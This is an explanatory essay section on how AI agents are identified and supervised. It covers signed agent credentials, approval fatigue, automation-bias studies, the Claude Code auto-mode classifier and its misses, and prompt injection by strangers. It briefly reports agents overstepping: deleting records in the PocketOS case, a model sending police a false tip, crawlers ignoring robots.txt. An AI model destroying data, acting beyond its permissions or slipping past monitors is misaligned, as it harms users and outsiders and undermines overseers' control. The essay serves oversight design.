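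Nothing forces a robot to obey a website's robots.txt file. The standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2022 states that the rules are not a form of access control, and a hostile visitor can use the file as a list of places to look. The system worked fairly well for search engines, which were few, easy to identify and dependent on the goodwill of websites. It has worked less well since AI companies began collecting pages to train their models. In 2024 TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for this access, reported that several AI companies were ignoring the file.

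A program can also give a false name. Current proposals would prevent this with digital signatures. The company that runs an agent keeps a secret key, signs each request with it and publishes a matching key that any website can use to check the signature. A website can then complain to that company, or block its agents without shutting out everyone else. A task force began work on a standard for this in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests.

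A signature shows which company runs an agent but not what its user allowed it to do. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed that agents carry a second credential that links the user, the agent and a list of permissions, such as booking a train for under £100 before Friday. It would be based on the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for agents that includes identity and authorisation.

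Signed identities would have shortened some of the delays in finding who was responsible for a runaway program. They wouldn't make agents behave well, and an agent that found and used someone else's credentials would appear under the wrong name. People who release harmful agents also have the least reason to sign them. Websites could let unsigned agents read public pages but not make payments or delete anything. Requiring a signature even for reading would let companies track what each user looks at and would add little safety.

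### Ordinary controls inside organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan had already developed part of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which Prospect contrasts with the warnings of "AI prophets". They pointed out in that paper that engineers can control a machine in many ways without understanding its motives, such as through audits, limited permissions, and circuit breakers that cut it off when something goes wrong.

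Companies have good reason to use such methods, because an agent that destroys records costs them money. Railway added a delay to the command within days of the PocketOS deletion. Uber sold its driverless car business in 2020, two years after the crash in Tempe.

In both cases, though, the change came after the harm. The incentive is also weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Anthropic lost little when one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and the police had to deal with it. Kapoor and colleagues rely on more than company self-interest. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. For agents, resilience would include keeping backups and making sure a hospital can still work when its computers are down.

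### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest published study of how people supervise agents is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which sells agents. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and some with agents that customers had built on its models.

Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January. Both figures are far below METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that habits change slowly.

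Claude Code originally asked permission for each action unless the user turned this off. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is probably true of many of them, but the same figures could arise if some users watched closely and others had stopped watching.

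In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for those on the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

The last figure is encouraging, but it still means about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. A Claude model classified the actions, with access only to what passed through Anthropic's service. It might well have missed a case like PocketOS, where the agent itself misjudged its command. Nearly half of all actions in the sample were in software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work. As agents spread to finance and medicine, the share of irreversible actions will probably rise.

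### What human approvers miss

An approval protects nobody if the person giving it has stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To judge that, we would need to know what share of the harmful requests they refused.

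Experiments in other fields have measured this more directly. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with scores that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists got 80 per cent right when the suggested score was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced got 82 and 46 per cent.

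This also affects the Utah trial, where doctors review prescriptions that the AI has already written. They may agree with the AI more often because they see its answer first. The state could check by having doctors prescribe for a few patients without seeing the AI's choices, then comparing their prescriptions with the AI's.

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who approves every action of an agent that usually behaves well is also looking for something rare.

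Anthropic has since replaced many of these approvals with a program. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to stop the action in 11 per cent of cases. He worries more about strangers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, since they can keep trying until something gets through.

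A classifier can pick out the irreversible actions for a person to review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and a person needs ten seconds to read a request properly. Reading them all would take almost three hours, while reading the eight would take 80 seconds. A larger share of those eight would deserve to be refused, which should also help the person stay alert. To find the right eight, the classifier should judge each command by what it can do, not by what the agent says it is for.

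These findings favour granting autonomy by degrees, but they count against treating human approval as the safest stage. They also weaken Mitchell and colleagues' case for semi-autonomous agents, unless people can sustain the human control for hours. A supervisor can probably keep up with setting limits in advance and handling a few serious requests, but probably not with approving every step.

### Four agents compared

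How much supervision an agent needs depends on more than its autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without people, and efficacy is how much it can change its environment. Goal complexity concerns how complicated a goal it can pursue, and generality how many roles and kinds of task it can handle. Four familiar kinds of agent might compare as follows:

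| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-tidying agent such as Sumpy | High, since it runs with nobody present | Low, limited to files on one system | Low | Low |
| Trading agent | High, since it acts too fast for approval | High, through other people's money | Medium, since it weighs profit against risk | Low |
| Warehouse robot | Medium, since a central system assigns its jobs | Medium, physical but confined to one building | Low | Low |
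| Driverless car | High within its mapped area | High, physical and among the public | Medium, since it must reach a destination safely and legally | Low |

Sumpy and the trading agent both work alone on narrow tasks, but a mistake by the trading agent can ruin a company. No person can approve trades as fast as Knight Capital's program made them, so the supervisor has to rely on an automatic limit. Nobody can approve a self-driving car's braking either, but the company can introduce the cars one district at a time and compare their crash record with that of human drivers. A warehouse robot needs a fence or sensors during normal work, and people need to watch it most closely when someone goes in to clear a jam.

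All four agents are low in generality, so their owners can list most of what might go wrong, which makes the agents easier to supervise. An agent built on a foundation model would be harder to supervise than Sumpy, even if it did the same job. It could write programs, search for credentials and send email, so its efficacy would depend on what it found on the disk as well as on what its owner meant to give it.

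None of the four dimensions covers whether damage can be undone, which can matter more than any of them. Two companies might run the same file-tidying agent with the same permissions. The one that keeps tested backups out of the agent's reach can let it run unattended overnight and read the log in the morning. The other should have someone approve every deletion until it has such backups.
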